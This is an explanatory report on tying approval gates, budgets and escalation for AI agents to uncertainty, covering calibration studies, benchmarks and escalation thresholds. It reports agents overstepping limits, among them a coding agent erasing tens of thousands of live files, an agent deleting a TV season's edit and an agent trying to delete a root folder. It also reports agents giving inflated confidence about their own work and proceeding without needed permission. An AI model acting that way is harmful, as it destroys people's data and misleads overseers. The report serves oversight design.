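# Scaling friction on AI agents' actions with uncertainty about their environment

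## What friction on an agent's actions means and why it might follow uncertainty

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions, with tools, software or a vehicle, to complete a task. Friction is anything that makes an action slower, more expensive or conditional on someone's consent. Companies put friction on their agents because an agent's mistakes have effects outside the conversation. An agent that misunderstands a database may delete it, whereas a chatbot with the same misunderstanding would only give bad advice. But friction also takes away some of the speed that makes an agent useful, so developers have to decide how much to apply and when. One proposal is to increase friction with uncertainty, so that an agent would work freely in environments like those it was tested in and face more checks as its environment became unfamiliar or began to change.

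### Forms of friction

Suppose that a company's servers are running out of space and an engineer tells a coding agent to delete the old files. The agent lists the folders, picks out files that look old and issues the commands that erase them. The company can slow it in several ways:

- An approval gate is a point at which an action waits until a person or a program allows it. Here the agent shows the engineer its list and deletes nothing until the engineer agrees.
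- A delay holds each deletion for, say, a day, during which anyone can object.
- A budget is a fixed limit on what an agent may spend, change or call in a session or period, such as 10,000 deletions per session.
- A rate limit caps the pace, for instance at 100 deletions a minute.
- A charge puts a price on risky actions. A deletion on a live server might use up fifty times as much of the agent's allowance as one on a test machine, which favours cheaper routes such as compressing the files.

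The agent can also stop on its own. Escalation, or deferral, means passing a decision to a person or a more capable model before acting. In the example, the agent would escalate by asking the engineer whether last year's invoices count as old.

Developers already use most of these. In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 people who build agents at IBM. One person's agent asked for confirmation before running a delete function. Others stopped an agent after too many attempts, gave it only narrow tools, or made sure someone could undo its actions. They worried about specific failures, such as an IT agent that a security team had flagged for trying to find and delete the root folder, which holds everything else on a machine. Twelve of the 35 also described a trade-off between safeguards and performance, since an agent with fewer tools and more checks does less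 for its users.

The friction an agent meets need not depend on its capability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, treats autonomy as a design decision and defines five levels of it by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The same deletion agent could work at any of these levels. If the engineer were the operator, the agent would suggest files and erase them only on command, whereas if the engineer were an observer, it would erase them while the engineer watched. Friction that rises with uncertainty would in effect move the agent between these levels during a task.

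### Ambiguous instructions, unfamiliar environments and volatile ones

"Uncertainty" covers several different troubles, and they call for different remedies.

The instruction may be ambiguous. "Old" could mean unopened for a year, replaced by a newer version, or left over from a closed project. An agent that knows the servers well may still be unable to tell which ones the engineer meant, so it makes sense to ask. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, applied this distinction by prompting an agent to report separate numbers at every step for its confidence in the next action and its uncertainty about the request. The agent asked the user a question whenever its uncertainty about the request reached a set level. Matsnev tested the method with five language models on simulated household tasks, half of which lacked a detail the agent needed.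 Performance was measured by F1, which is higher when an agent asks the questions it should and lower when it asks unnecessary ones. The average F1 score was 73% higher than with a prompt that produced a single confidence number, and 36% higher than with one that also kept past confidence in the agent's memory.

An environment is unfamiliar if it differs from those in which the agent was trained or tested. A case from September 2026 resembles the example of the company's servers. According to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, a developer wrote in a since-deleted Reddit post that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had erased 48,218 live files in 103 seconds. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* ("I broke something", 2026) gives the details. The developer had told the agent to copy some files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of the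 eleven tasks went well. The last was to rebuild the test copy, which contained 614 Windows folders that were pointers to the live files. While clearing out the copy, the agent treated the pointers as ordinary folders and erased the live files they pointed to. It deleted about 55,550 files when it should have deleted only about 7,300. The instruction was clear and nothing was changing on the machine, but the agent used commands that were wrong for the way these folders worked.

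In a volatile environment, conditions change quickly or unpredictably while the agent works. Suppose the agent lists the unused files at 9:00, a colleague starts a job at 9:05 that reads one of them, and the agent deletes that file at 9:10. The remedy is to check again just before acting. Asking the engineer at 9:02 would not have helped, because the approval would have been based on a list that was out of date by 9:10. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents, includes such conditions. Events happen without any action by the agent, and some are decoys that resemble the events that matter. Some tasks also require the agent to act at a particular moment, such as buying an item as soon as it comes into stock.

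*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey by Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), points out that a single confidence score hides these differences. It matches ambiguity with asking for clarification, missing knowledge with looking things up or escalating, and unreliable tools or surroundings with verification and repeated queries. In theory, one can separate noise in a task from ignorance about it by comparing many models that all fit the training data. Their average individual uncertainty measures the noise, and their disagreement measures the ignorance. But a company normally runs only one model, so the measured disagreement is zero and the model's ignorance looks like noise in the task.

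### Three ways to set the amount

Fixed friction applies the same rule to every action of a given type. For example, all deletions might need approval, or each session might be limited to 10,000 deletions. An advantage of fixed friction is that it requires no estimates. A limit of 10,000 would have saved most of the developer's files in September, even though the agent gave no sign of trouble until afterwards.

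Friction set by the stakes depends on how much damage an action could do and whether anyone could reverse it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common version with three stages. One set of rules blocks dangerous actions, another lets low-risk actions through, and whatever remains goes to a person. A company can also vary the rules by environment, allowing free deletion on test machines but requiring a check on live servers. Reversibility is hard to judge from the action alone, because a deletion that would be a nuisance with a working backup can be permanent without one. In October 2026, an agent with access to a production server reportedly deleted the finished edit of a Swedish television season (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*). The programme director blamed a failed backup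 system, and the broadcaster TV4 blamed "the human factor" rather than AI.

Friction that rises with uncertainty depends on how likely the agent is to be wrong, whatever the action. The three rules give different answers for the same set of deletions:

| Deletion | Fixed: every deletion waits | Set by the stakes | Rises with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary files on a well-known test machine | Waits | Runs | Runs |
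| The only copy of customer records, on a well-known server | Waits | Waits | Runs |
| Apparently disposable copies, behind an unfamiliar kind of folder | Waits | Runs | Waits |

The bottom row, the September case, shows what uncertainty could add to a rule about stakes, because the misunderstanding that made the action dangerous also made the stakes look low. The middle row shows why uncertainty makes a poor rule on its own, since an agent that is right 99 times in 100 will eventually erase the only copy of something.

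Any scheme that scales friction runs as a loop. It starts with a signal that suggests the agent may not be able to handle its situation reliably, such as a folder type absent from its tests or a low stated confidence. A rule turns the signal into an amount of friction. Often the rule sets a threshold, and the agent must escalate when its estimated probability of being right falls below it. A gate then holds the command until a reviewer, human or model, allows or refuses it. The outcome can feed back into the rule. After a wrong deletion, for example, the company might raise the threshold so that the agent asks more often. A failure in any one part can undermine the whole loop, as when the signal never fires or the reviewer approves everything.

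### The case for scaling

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), gives the fullest statement of the idea. It starts from the "zone of indifference", a term from the study of organisations for the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without thinking critically about them. For a current AI agent, safety training and system instructions set the limits of that zone, and the agent carries out any request that breaks no hard rule.

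This becomes more dangerous as agents pass work to one another. The engineer tells a planning agent to free up space. The planning agent tells a second agent to clear out finished projects, and the second gives a third a list of folders to delete. Each instruction is permissible, yet the company's lawyers may need those folders for a court case. A list of forbidden commands would not catch the error, because deleting folders is allowed and the mistake is deleting these ones now. Tomašev and colleagues therefore call for "dynamic cognitive friction", meaning that an agent should recognise when a technically safe request is ambiguous enough in its context to justify challenging whoever sent it or asking a person to verify it.

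They apply the same idea to the people who oversee agents. Routine work should proceed without interruption, but the system should demand a justification or manual intervention when uncertainty is higher or a situation is unforeseen. They would let a task run smoothly if it has low criticality *or* low uncertainty. Taken literally, this would let a confident agent delete the only customer records without interruption. Elsewhere they want mandatory human approval, where appropriate, for access to sensitive systems in high-stakes fields, whatever the agent's confidence. These two rules are consistent only if the stakes set a minimum level of friction and uncertainty adds to it. They report no experiment on the framework.

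Agents comply so readily partly because of how developers score them. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) calls the incentive to proceed without the information, evidence or permission that an action needs "compliance bias". AgentBench, a widely used test, scores its database tasks on the final state of the table, so an agent that correctly guesses a missing record number scores as well as one that checked. Some tests of web agents give zero both to an agent that declines to act and to one that leaks a user's credit card details.

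One proposed form of friction is a pause with a stated reason. The agent stops and asks for a required detail if it is missing, runs one limited check if it cannot confirm the state of the system, or requests approval if nobody has authorised the step. In a preliminary test on 144 scenarios with seven model families, a program that enforced such pauses blocked 87.5–91% of hazardous actions but left only 75–92% of the authorised scenarios usable.

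### The case against

Scaling friction with uncertainty requires an estimate of that uncertainty, and the agent's own estimate is unreliable. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 hard programming tasks and had each model estimate the chance that its finished work was correct. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates averaged 73%, but its true success rate was 35%. The corresponding figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. Drops in confidence during the work were little better as a guide, because confidence fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed. Later models may judge themselves better, but in experiments from August 2026, Lin and colleagues found that agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the number of steps the agent had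 taken.

Friction that relies on an agent to act on its own uncertainty may fail even when the agent reports that uncertainty accurately. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models could often state their uncertainty accurately but then failed to act on it, even when wrong answers carried severe penalties. One alternative is a trigger that doesn't depend on the model's judgment. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian derive the trigger from the requirements of the operation, so that a deletion stops when the target's real location is unconfirmed, however sure the agent is. A check like that would have caught the September error. But somebody has to think of the check beforehand, and people are least likely to have done so for an unfamiliar environment.

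The reviewers' attention is another limit. People who answer many similar requests develop approval fatigue, losing attention and agreeing by reflex. Tomašev and colleagues accept this, which is part of why they keep friction away from routine work. But a change in the environment can make every agent in a fleet unsure at once, as a blackout in San Francisco did to driverless cars, and the reviewers then receive all the requests together.

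Waiting can also do damage. Checks add time and computing cost, and Tomašev and colleagues worry that safety could become a luxury, leaving poorer users to rely on unchecked agents. In a volatile environment, the delay may defeat the purpose of the task. For example, an agent that must buy an item the moment it appears fails if it has to wait for approval.

Sometimes the delay hurts someone who had no part in the decision. Relocated harm is harm that friction prevents in one place but causes in another. Suppose the deletion agent finds an unfamiliar folder at midnight and escalates to the engineer, who is asleep. The gate protects the files, but the servers fill up at three and the shop's customers can't place orders until morning. If the company measures its gate by counting wrong deletions, it will miss the lost orders.

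## Detecting an unfamiliar or changing environment

Friction can rise with uncertainty only if something detects that the environment is unfamiliar or changing. Suppose the deletion agent moves from a test machine to a live server with a kind of folder it has never encountered. Without an alert, the agent works as freely as before. But if every server triggers an alert, the engineer has to approve everything and friction is fixed again. The alert could come from the agent, a program that monitors it, or a person who knows the server is different.

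### Possible signals

The method that needs the least computation is to ask the agent how confident it is. This adds almost none and works with any model. But Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, point out that stated confidence has no theoretical grounding, so an agent that reports 90% confidence is not guaranteed to be right nine times in ten. They add that stated confidence becomes inflated as the agent's record of its own work grows longer and noisier.

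Token probabilities are another source of evidence about an agent's uncertainty. A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens and computes a probability for each. Low probabilities suggest that it was unsure what to write. Reading them takes no extra computation, but the companies behind most leading models don't consistently release them. Token probabilities also mix doubt about the action with doubt about the wording. For example, an agent may give "remove" and "delete" similar probabilities even when it has no doubt about which folder it means.

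A company can also run the same step several times and see whether the answers differ. Mao (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, says five to ten runs are usual, which takes about five to ten times as much computation as a single run. The answers may differ only because there are several good ways to do the job, such as compressing old files or moving them elsewhere. They can also agree and still be wrong. When Kaddour and colleagues asked three different models to predict the outcome of programming tasks before starting, all three made the same prediction on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

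A fourth method measures how much the environment differs from known cases. A program compares the folders, tools and error messages the agent encounters with a record of those in the agent's tests, and raises an alarm when the match is poor. This requires a good record and a way to tell which differences matter. A single read-only folder on an otherwise familiar server may ruin the agent's plan, even though a thousand unfamiliar files may be harmless.

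The remaining signals come from outside the agent, so they don't depend on its judgment of itself. They include counts of errors and timeouts, failed checks on the agent's results, and alerts from an operator, such as a message that engineers are moving the server's storage tonight. But a command that deletes the wrong folder can finish without an error, and an operator can only announce a change that someone knows about.

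A useful confidence signal must be calibrated, and it must also help separate the agent's likely errors from its likely successes. Calibration means that stated confidence matches how often the agent is right, so 80% of the deletions it calls 80% certain should be correct. Formally, Pr(*Y* = 1 | *c* = *p*) = *p*, where *c* is the reported confidence and *Y* is 1 when the agent is right. Lin and colleagues note that a perfectly calibrated signal can still be uninformative. If an agent gets 80% of its deletions right and reports 80% every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but an engineer can't tell from the reports which deletions to check.

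The signal must therefore also rank successes above failures. Researchers usually measure this by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failure. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

### Why many steps are harder than one answer

Researchers developed most of these methods for single answers, but an agent has to get many steps right. Suppose a task has 50 steps, any mistake makes the whole task fail, and each step independently has a 99% chance of being right. The agent would succeed about 60% of the time. At 98% per step, it would succeed only about 36% of the time, so an error of one percentage point in the estimate for each step changes the estimate for the whole task by about 24 points.

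Real tasks don't follow this arithmetic, because agents recover from some mistakes and compound others. Mao describes how a confident mistake can make the next step look more certain. For example, if the deletion agent searches the wrong server for recent uses of a file and finds none, it becomes more confident that nobody needs the file. Mao proposes carrying confidence forward from step to step but discounting it whenever a tool's output differs from what the model predicted.

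Oh and colleagues write the total uncertainty of a task as a sum:

*U*(task) = *U*(request) + Σ [*U*(action) + *U*(response)]

The sum covers all the steps, and a response is whatever a user or tool returns. Most existing methods estimate only the action terms. The responses come from people and programs that behave differently from the agent's model. When Oh and colleagues had an agent's model estimate how likely a simulated customer's messages were, its estimates differed markedly from those of the model that wrote them.

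Some actions also reduce uncertainty, such as asking a customer for a travel date, but a simple average over steps treats them like any other action. On simulated customer-service tasks in telecoms, average uncertainty fell more sharply towards the end of failed runs than of successful ones. Across two models, two kinds of task and three signals, AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.69, where 0.5 is chance. Researchers have little data for improving on this because only four of the 44 agent benchmarks in the survey score every turn. The others can't be used to check whether an agent's uncertainty at a given step was justified.

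A signal of uncertainty has to be accurate early enough in a run to be useful. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on difficult research questions that took many searches to answer. At the end of a run, the agent's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no signal averaged more than 0.60, and all were still below 0.70 when the run was 90% complete. Combining five signals didn't help.

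Li and colleagues attribute this largely to "path switching", in which an agent abandons one line of search for another. On one set of questions, 87% of runs contained at least one switch, and the average was 8.5 per run. Confidence in a line of search is a poor guide to the outcome if the agent is about to drop that line. In one run, the agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches, but the fourth search combined the clues and led to the right man. If the agent had been set to call in a person when its confidence fell below 60%, it would have done so just as it was about to succeed.

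They recommend letting the agent finish and restarting it if its final confidence is low. This suits research questions, where a failed attempt wastes only time and money, but it wouldn't suit the deletion agent, which would report low confidence only after deleting the files.

### Overconfidence about success

Final confidence is also much less informative in some kinds of work. When Kaddour and colleagues had models review finished code written by another copy of the same model, the AUROC was only 0.51 to 0.58. The gap may exist because a research agent can check an answer against every clue in the question, whereas code can look right and still fail tests that the agent never sees. The two experiments also used different models and ways of asking, so the type of work may not explain all of the gap.

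The estimates were more often too high than too low. Across all models and methods, they were at least 70% on 62% of failed tasks, but below 30% on only 11% of successful ones. A threshold on stated confidence would therefore let most failures through. Stopping the agent whenever its confidence fell would have interrupted 97% of Claude Opus 4.5's tasks.

When asked to look for bugs instead of judging whether the code was correct, the reviewer confidently predicted success on 45% of failed tasks, down from 72%. The change also roughly doubled the cost of a review. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the new prompt lowered confidence by about the same amount on good and bad code, so an operator could have got the same benefit by lowering its original estimates by that amount. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 lowered their estimates more on bad code, but with 100 tasks those differences could be due to chance.

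Training may do better than prompting. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a method that rewards an agent at every step for how well its confidence predicts the task's outcome. The reward is a proper scoring rule, so the agent gets the highest average reward by reporting its true chance of success. The method made a weak agent's confidence a reliable early signal across several environments, which suggests that the poor results halfway through a task aren't inevitable.

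Such training also has to work in environments where the agent wasn't trained. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) cites an established statistical result that the relation between confidence and success changes when the underlying success rate changes. An unfamiliar environment is likely to lower the success rate, so calibration may fail just when a company needs it to trigger friction.

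### When one assumption fails

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, measured how far success falls when an environment stops matching an agent's expectations. They built a system called AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), which changes one thing about a task that an agent can already solve. All the tasks involve typing commands into a computer terminal. AGNI works in four steps:

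1. GPT-5.5 attempts the original task several times, and AGNI keeps the task if at least one attempt succeeds.
2. A model reads the attempts and lists what they took for granted, such as permission to write to a certain folder.
3. AGNI alters the environment so that one of these assumptions is false. The instructions and the scoring stay the same.
4. It keeps the altered task only if the old solution now fails, a revised solution works, and GPT-5.5 can solve the task by adapting to the change.

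Singh and colleagues produced 140 pairs of original and altered tasks from Endless Terminals, 118 from TB-Lite and 87 from Terminal-Bench 2. Seven models attempted each task five times. Nobody told them about the change, and they could not ask for help. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded on the original and altered tasks.

| Model | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2 |
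|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 → 74.5 | 93.2 → 71.7 | 88.8 → 79.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 → 61.9 | 65.0 → 39.5 | 75.9 → 46.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 → 74.7 | 83.6 → 58.3 | 73.8 → 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 → 74.2 | 70.2 → 49.3 | 66.0 → 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 → 29.4 | 52.7 → 17.6 | 28.0 → 13.3 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 → 35.5 | 48.3 → 16.6 | 40.0 → 16.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 → 23.6 | 32.4 → 10.3 | 21.1 → 6.9 |
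| Average fall, in points | 30.7 | 26.0 | 16.5 |

Every model did worse on every altered set, and success on the original tasks didn't reliably predict success on the altered ones. GPT-5.4-mini beat Kimi-2.6 on the original Endless Terminals tasks but fell 13 points behind it on the altered ones. The average success rate on that set dropped from 84% to 53%. An agent with these average success rates that always reported 84% confidence would be perfectly calibrated on the original tasks but 31 points overconfident on the altered ones. These results don't show how much agents' success rates would drop in ordinary use, because AGNI selects changes that defeat a known solution.

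Most agents did run into the change. On the Endless Terminals set, a GPT-5.5 judge read each attempt and marked whether the agent recognised that something was unexpected, diagnosed the cause, and found a way round it. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised the problem about equally often, in 80.6% and 80.0% of attempts. But GPT-5.5 diagnosed it in 78.5% and successfully revised its approach in 77.5%, compared with 55.3% and 47.1% for Grok-4.20.

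An agent can notice a problem and still fail. In one task, the agent had to recover a new biography and a page layout from a website's history in Git, a program that keeps old versions of files. AGNI had switched on a Git feature that reused an earlier decision to keep the old biography. In two attempts, Kimi-2.6 saw a notice about this and recognised the old text. It fetched the new biography and passed in one attempt, but in the other it accepted Git's report that the conflict was resolved and saved the old text.

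A gate that stopped the agents whenever they noticed something odd would have interrupted GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 about equally often. Most of GPT-5.5's interruptions would have been unnecessary, because it usually solved the problem itself, but Grok-4.20 noticed a problem and got no further in about a third of its attempts. An operator would have to know which kind of agent it had. The gate would also have missed the fifth of attempts in which the agent noticed nothing odd.

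Repeated failure may be a more selective trigger. Grok-4.20 repeated a failed approach, or a superficial variant of it, in 41% of attempts, compared with 10% for GPT-5.5. After one such repeat, Grok-4.20's next step was another repeat 45% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.5. A program could check for repeated failed commands without asking the agent anything, although it might miss superficial variants.

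Singh and colleagues also tested instructions that stated exactly what had changed but gave no advice on how to respond. On the Endless Terminals set, these instructions recovered 71.7% of the lost success on average, ranging from 59.2% to 82.1% across the models. This is the closest the experiment comes to an operator's alert, but few operators could describe a change so exactly. The agents also had the information before they started, whereas help requested from a person usually comes partway through the task. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much success the agents would have regained by escalating.

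Training can reduce how much help an agent needs. Ordinary training on terminal tasks raised the success rate of a small model, Qwen3-8B, from 36% to 57% on original tasks but only from 7% to 11% on altered ones. When half the training tasks were altered versions of the other half, the success rate reached 60% on original tasks and 29% on altered ones.

### Tools that change without notice

AGNI made its changes before the agent started work, but in a volatile environment, something that worked an hour ago may stop working. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapted a psychological test in which people sort cards by a rule that changes without warning. Agents handled scheduling requests over 90 turns with three groups of interchangeable tools. Only one group worked at a time, and the working group could change silently at turns 15, 40 and 65. Calls to the other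 groups failed.

Some agents settled into a routine and kept to it after it stopped working. When the third group first became the working one, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite completed only 39% of its turns. GPT-5.5 completed 87%, mostly by calling several groups at once, so many of its calls were useless.

Ye then told the agents to reuse the tool that had last succeeded and to switch groups after a failure. The main score is the product of the shares of calls that went to the working group after each change. GPT-5.5's score rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 0.38 to 0.74, but MiMo-V2.5 (0.13 to 0.15) and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (0.25 to 0.32) improved little. GPT-5.5 was already completing most turns, so much of its gain came from making fewer unnecessary calls.

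This was an easy test of the instruction, because a failed call always meant that the agent was using the wrong tools. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) made failures ambiguous. Agents had to work out by trial and error what 28 tools with meaningless names did, then use them in five consecutive tasks. Between tasks, a quarter of the names moved to different tools. In another condition, 15% of valid calls timed out at random, and in a third, agents had to finish certain tasks within ten actions.

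The 15 models completed all five tasks in an average of 93% of sessions with ordinary names and no disruptions, but in only 3% with meaningless names and all three disruptions. Meaningless names alone lowered the figure to 32%, about two thirds of the total drop. But agents that coped with each disruption separately failed when the disruptions were combined. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, completed every session with moving names and every session with random timeouts, but none with all three disruptions together.

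The agents had trouble telling noise from real change. An agent should retry after a random timeout but revise its beliefs after a name has moved. GPT-5.4 retried 59% of timed-out calls when timeouts were the only disruption, but 44% when names were also moving. Claude Sonnet 5 used outdated names 2.3 times per task when names were moving and 5.3 times when it faced all the disruptions at once.

Each change moved seven tool names in a circle. When a name called the wrong tool, an agent that had recorded what every name did could look up that tool's old name, try it next, and repeat until it found the tool it wanted, within six extra calls. Toh and colleagues calculate that this would take about four extra actions per task on average, or 17 over the four tasks that followed a change. Gemini 3.1 Pro instead searched exhaustively, which raised its average from 81 actions per session to 152.

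Agents also didn't reliably stop when they were lost. In failed sessions, GPT-5.4 always quit early, while Claude Sonnet 5 nearly always continued until it ran out of actions. Training may contribute to this. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that tool-using agents lost accuracy in altered environments whether they had learned from examples or from rewards. Those that learned from rewards also showed "boundary blindness", meaning they had trouble recognising tasks they couldn't complete. Lv and colleagues attribute this to rewards that favour reaching the goal.

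Even an announcement may not be enough if it is vague. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) tested five models in a grid game with hidden rules, unreliable sensors and periodic shifts in conditions. The game's log flagged shifts as they happened, but some agents failed to adjust. The four stronger models won between 22% and 50% of games, depending on grid size. The game combined so many difficulties that the result doesn't isolate the value of the flag, but it does suggest that AGNI's exact descriptions of each change helped more than a bare warning would have.

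### A downturn that agents failed to prepare for

Some changes are gradual, and an agent that waits for a failure will respond too late. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes *EnterpriseArena*, a simulation in which an agent runs a lending company's finances for 132 months. Each month, the agent can try to raise money, do nothing, or close the books to get an accurate view of the company's position. A successful funding request takes one to six months to bring in cash, and the simulation ends if the company runs out of cash.

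Only 16% of runs by 11 models survived to the end. Most failures came between months 40 and 60, when good economic conditions turned bad. Two experienced finance professionals both survived. They built up cash in the first 20 months and used 94% of their actions to close the books. Among the models, only Qwen3.5-9B built a comparable reserve, and it survived 80% of its runs.

The failed agents either didn't look for information or didn't act on it. GPT-5.4 did nothing in 99% of months and never survived. A much larger Qwen model used forecasts heavily but never closed the books, and put off raising money until the cash was nearly gone. A trigger based on falling cash would have fired in all these runs, but possibly too late for new money to arrive. An operator's rule requiring the agent to close the books every few months, however confident it was, would have produced a usable signal much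 earlier.

### Choosing a trigger

An agent's confidence midway through a task is too unreliable to set the level of friction on its own. Agents often succeed after reporting low confidence, and high confidence doesn't justify removing a check. Confidence at the end of a task can help operators decide which finished work to review, but only if they have measured how well it predicts success on that kind of work.

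Observable failures are a better trigger while the agent is working, provided that the rule allows for noise. If 15% of valid calls time out at random, as in *ScrambleToolBench*, a gate that closes after one failure will interrupt 15% of valid calls. A gate that closes only when an immediate retry also fails will interrupt about 2% (0.15 × 0.15), and it will still close when a tool has stopped working. Changes that cause no error need a check on the result, such as a count of live files before and after each batch of deletions.

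Operator alerts have the strongest evidence, since AGNI's agents regained most of their lost success when they knew what had changed. When someone can see a change coming or affecting many agents at once, as in the San Francisco blackout, it makes sense to raise friction from outside without waiting for each agent to become unsure.

Outside signals therefore look better than self-assessment for triggering friction, although none of these experiments compared the two as triggers for escalation on the same tasks. Outside signals miss changes that nobody has announced and no check covers. In those cases, an agent's specific report that a folder or a reply looks wrong may be more useful than its confidence score, because even Grok-4.20 noticed four in five of AGNI's changes. But Singh and colleagues analysed only the altered tasks, so it is unknown how often the same agents would raise a false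 alarm when nothing had changed.

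## When to act and when to ask: setting the threshold

An agent that can estimate its chance of being right still needs a threshold below which it must ask a human. With a threshold of 99%, the deletion agent would ask the engineer about almost every folder. At 50%, it would delete folders even when it was barely more likely to be right than wrong. The right threshold depends on how disruptive a question would be compared with how harmful a mistake would be.

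### The basic rule

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the threshold from two costs. Let *a* be the cost of asking, such as ten minutes of the engineer's time, and *e* the cost of a wrong deletion. A correct deletion costs nothing. If the agent is right with probability *p*, deleting without asking costs (1 − *p*) × *e* on average, while asking always costs *a*. Asking is therefore cheaper when *a* < (1 − *p*) × *e*, which rearranges to:

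*p* < 1 − *a*/*e*

If a wrong deletion is as bad as four questions, the confidence threshold for deleting is 1 − 1/4 = 75%. At 70% confidence, the expected harm from deleting equals that of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 questions, so the agent should ask. At 80%, it equals that of 0.8 questions, so the agent should delete. If confidence is calibrated, any other threshold leads to more expected harm. The threshold depends only on how bad a wrong deletion is relative to a question, so the company doesn't have to put a price on either.

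The rule assumes that the engineer always gives the right answer. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) drops that assumption. If the engineer is right with probability *q*, the expected loss from asking is *a* + (1 − *q*) × *e*, and the threshold becomes *q* − *a*/*e*. With an engineer who is right 90% of the time, the threshold falls from 75% to 65%. So if the environment is unfamiliar to the engineer too, the agent should ask less readily than under the basic rule, because the engineer's answers are less reliable.

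Asking users too often can make their answers worse. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) warns that a threshold chosen only to prevent machine errors trains users to approve requests by reflex. The resulting human errors are harder to see than an agent's wrong deletion, which tempts a company to keep raising the threshold.

An agent also has no reason to ask a question if the answer can't change what it does. Suppose it can't tell whether "old" means unopened for 12 months or for 18, but every file it has found has been unopened for five years. Both definitions cover all of the files, so the agent doesn't need to ask even though it is uncertain about the request.

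*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh et al., 2026) builds this idea into a method called REVOIR. The agent lists several things the user might mean and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers to a possible question and estimates how much those answers would improve its action. It asks only if the estimated improvement outweighs the burden of asking. When the answer would always prevent the error, this gives the same result as the basic rule.

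In simulated cooking tasks where users had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. On ambiguous factual questions, two variants that tried to reduce uncertainty for its own sake were about as accurate as REVOIR, but with GPT-5.4-mini they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. Language models played the users in all these tests, so the savings with real people may differ. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in four domains, including medical diagnosis and flight booking. Its method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives without any tuning.

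### What an unfamiliar environment changes

None of these formulas contains a term for unfamiliarity. If the agent's confidence is calibrated, unfamiliarity already lowers *p*, so the agent asks more often at the same threshold.

Suppose an agent must deal with 100 folders on a server it knows well. It is 95% confident about 90 of them and 60% confident about the other 10, and both figures are accurate. If it asks whenever its confidence is below 75%, it asks 10 questions. On an unfamiliar server with 100 folders, it is 95% confident about only 40 and 60% confident about the other 60, so the same rule leads to 60 questions, a sixfold increase in friction.

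If the company also raises the threshold to 97% because the server is unfamiliar, the agent asks about all 100 folders. The 40 extra questions prevent two wrong deletions on average, which would have done as much harm as eight questions. The company has counted the same uncertainty twice, once in the agent's confidence and again in the threshold.

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) uses a bridge to show what an agent gains from knowing where it is unreliable. The pylons are things an AI system knows, and the gaps between them alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average gap is 5 metres, but a person walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average gap they experience is 6.8 metres. Someone who can tolerate 6 metres should refuse to cross if they can't see the pylons. If they can see them, they can use the short spans and avoid the long ones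 with the same tolerance. Similarly, an accurate estimate of an agent's success rate in each folder is more useful to a company than an average over all its servers.

All this depends on the agent's confidence falling when it should. There are three good reasons to raise the threshold itself in an unfamiliar or volatile environment: the agent's confidence may be inflated, its errors may do more damage, or it may be able to learn something by waiting.

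### Inflated confidence

Suppose the agent always overstates its chance of being right by 15 percentage points, so that when it reports 75%, the true figure is 60%. With a threshold of 75%, it will delete folders when it has only a 60% chance of being right, and each of those deletions will do as much harm, on average, as asking 1.6 questions. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that a constant bias simply shifts the threshold the agent really applies, and that a larger bias leads to a greater expected loss. To restore the intended threshold, the company can either subtract 15 points from every estimate or raise the stated threshold from 75% to 90%.

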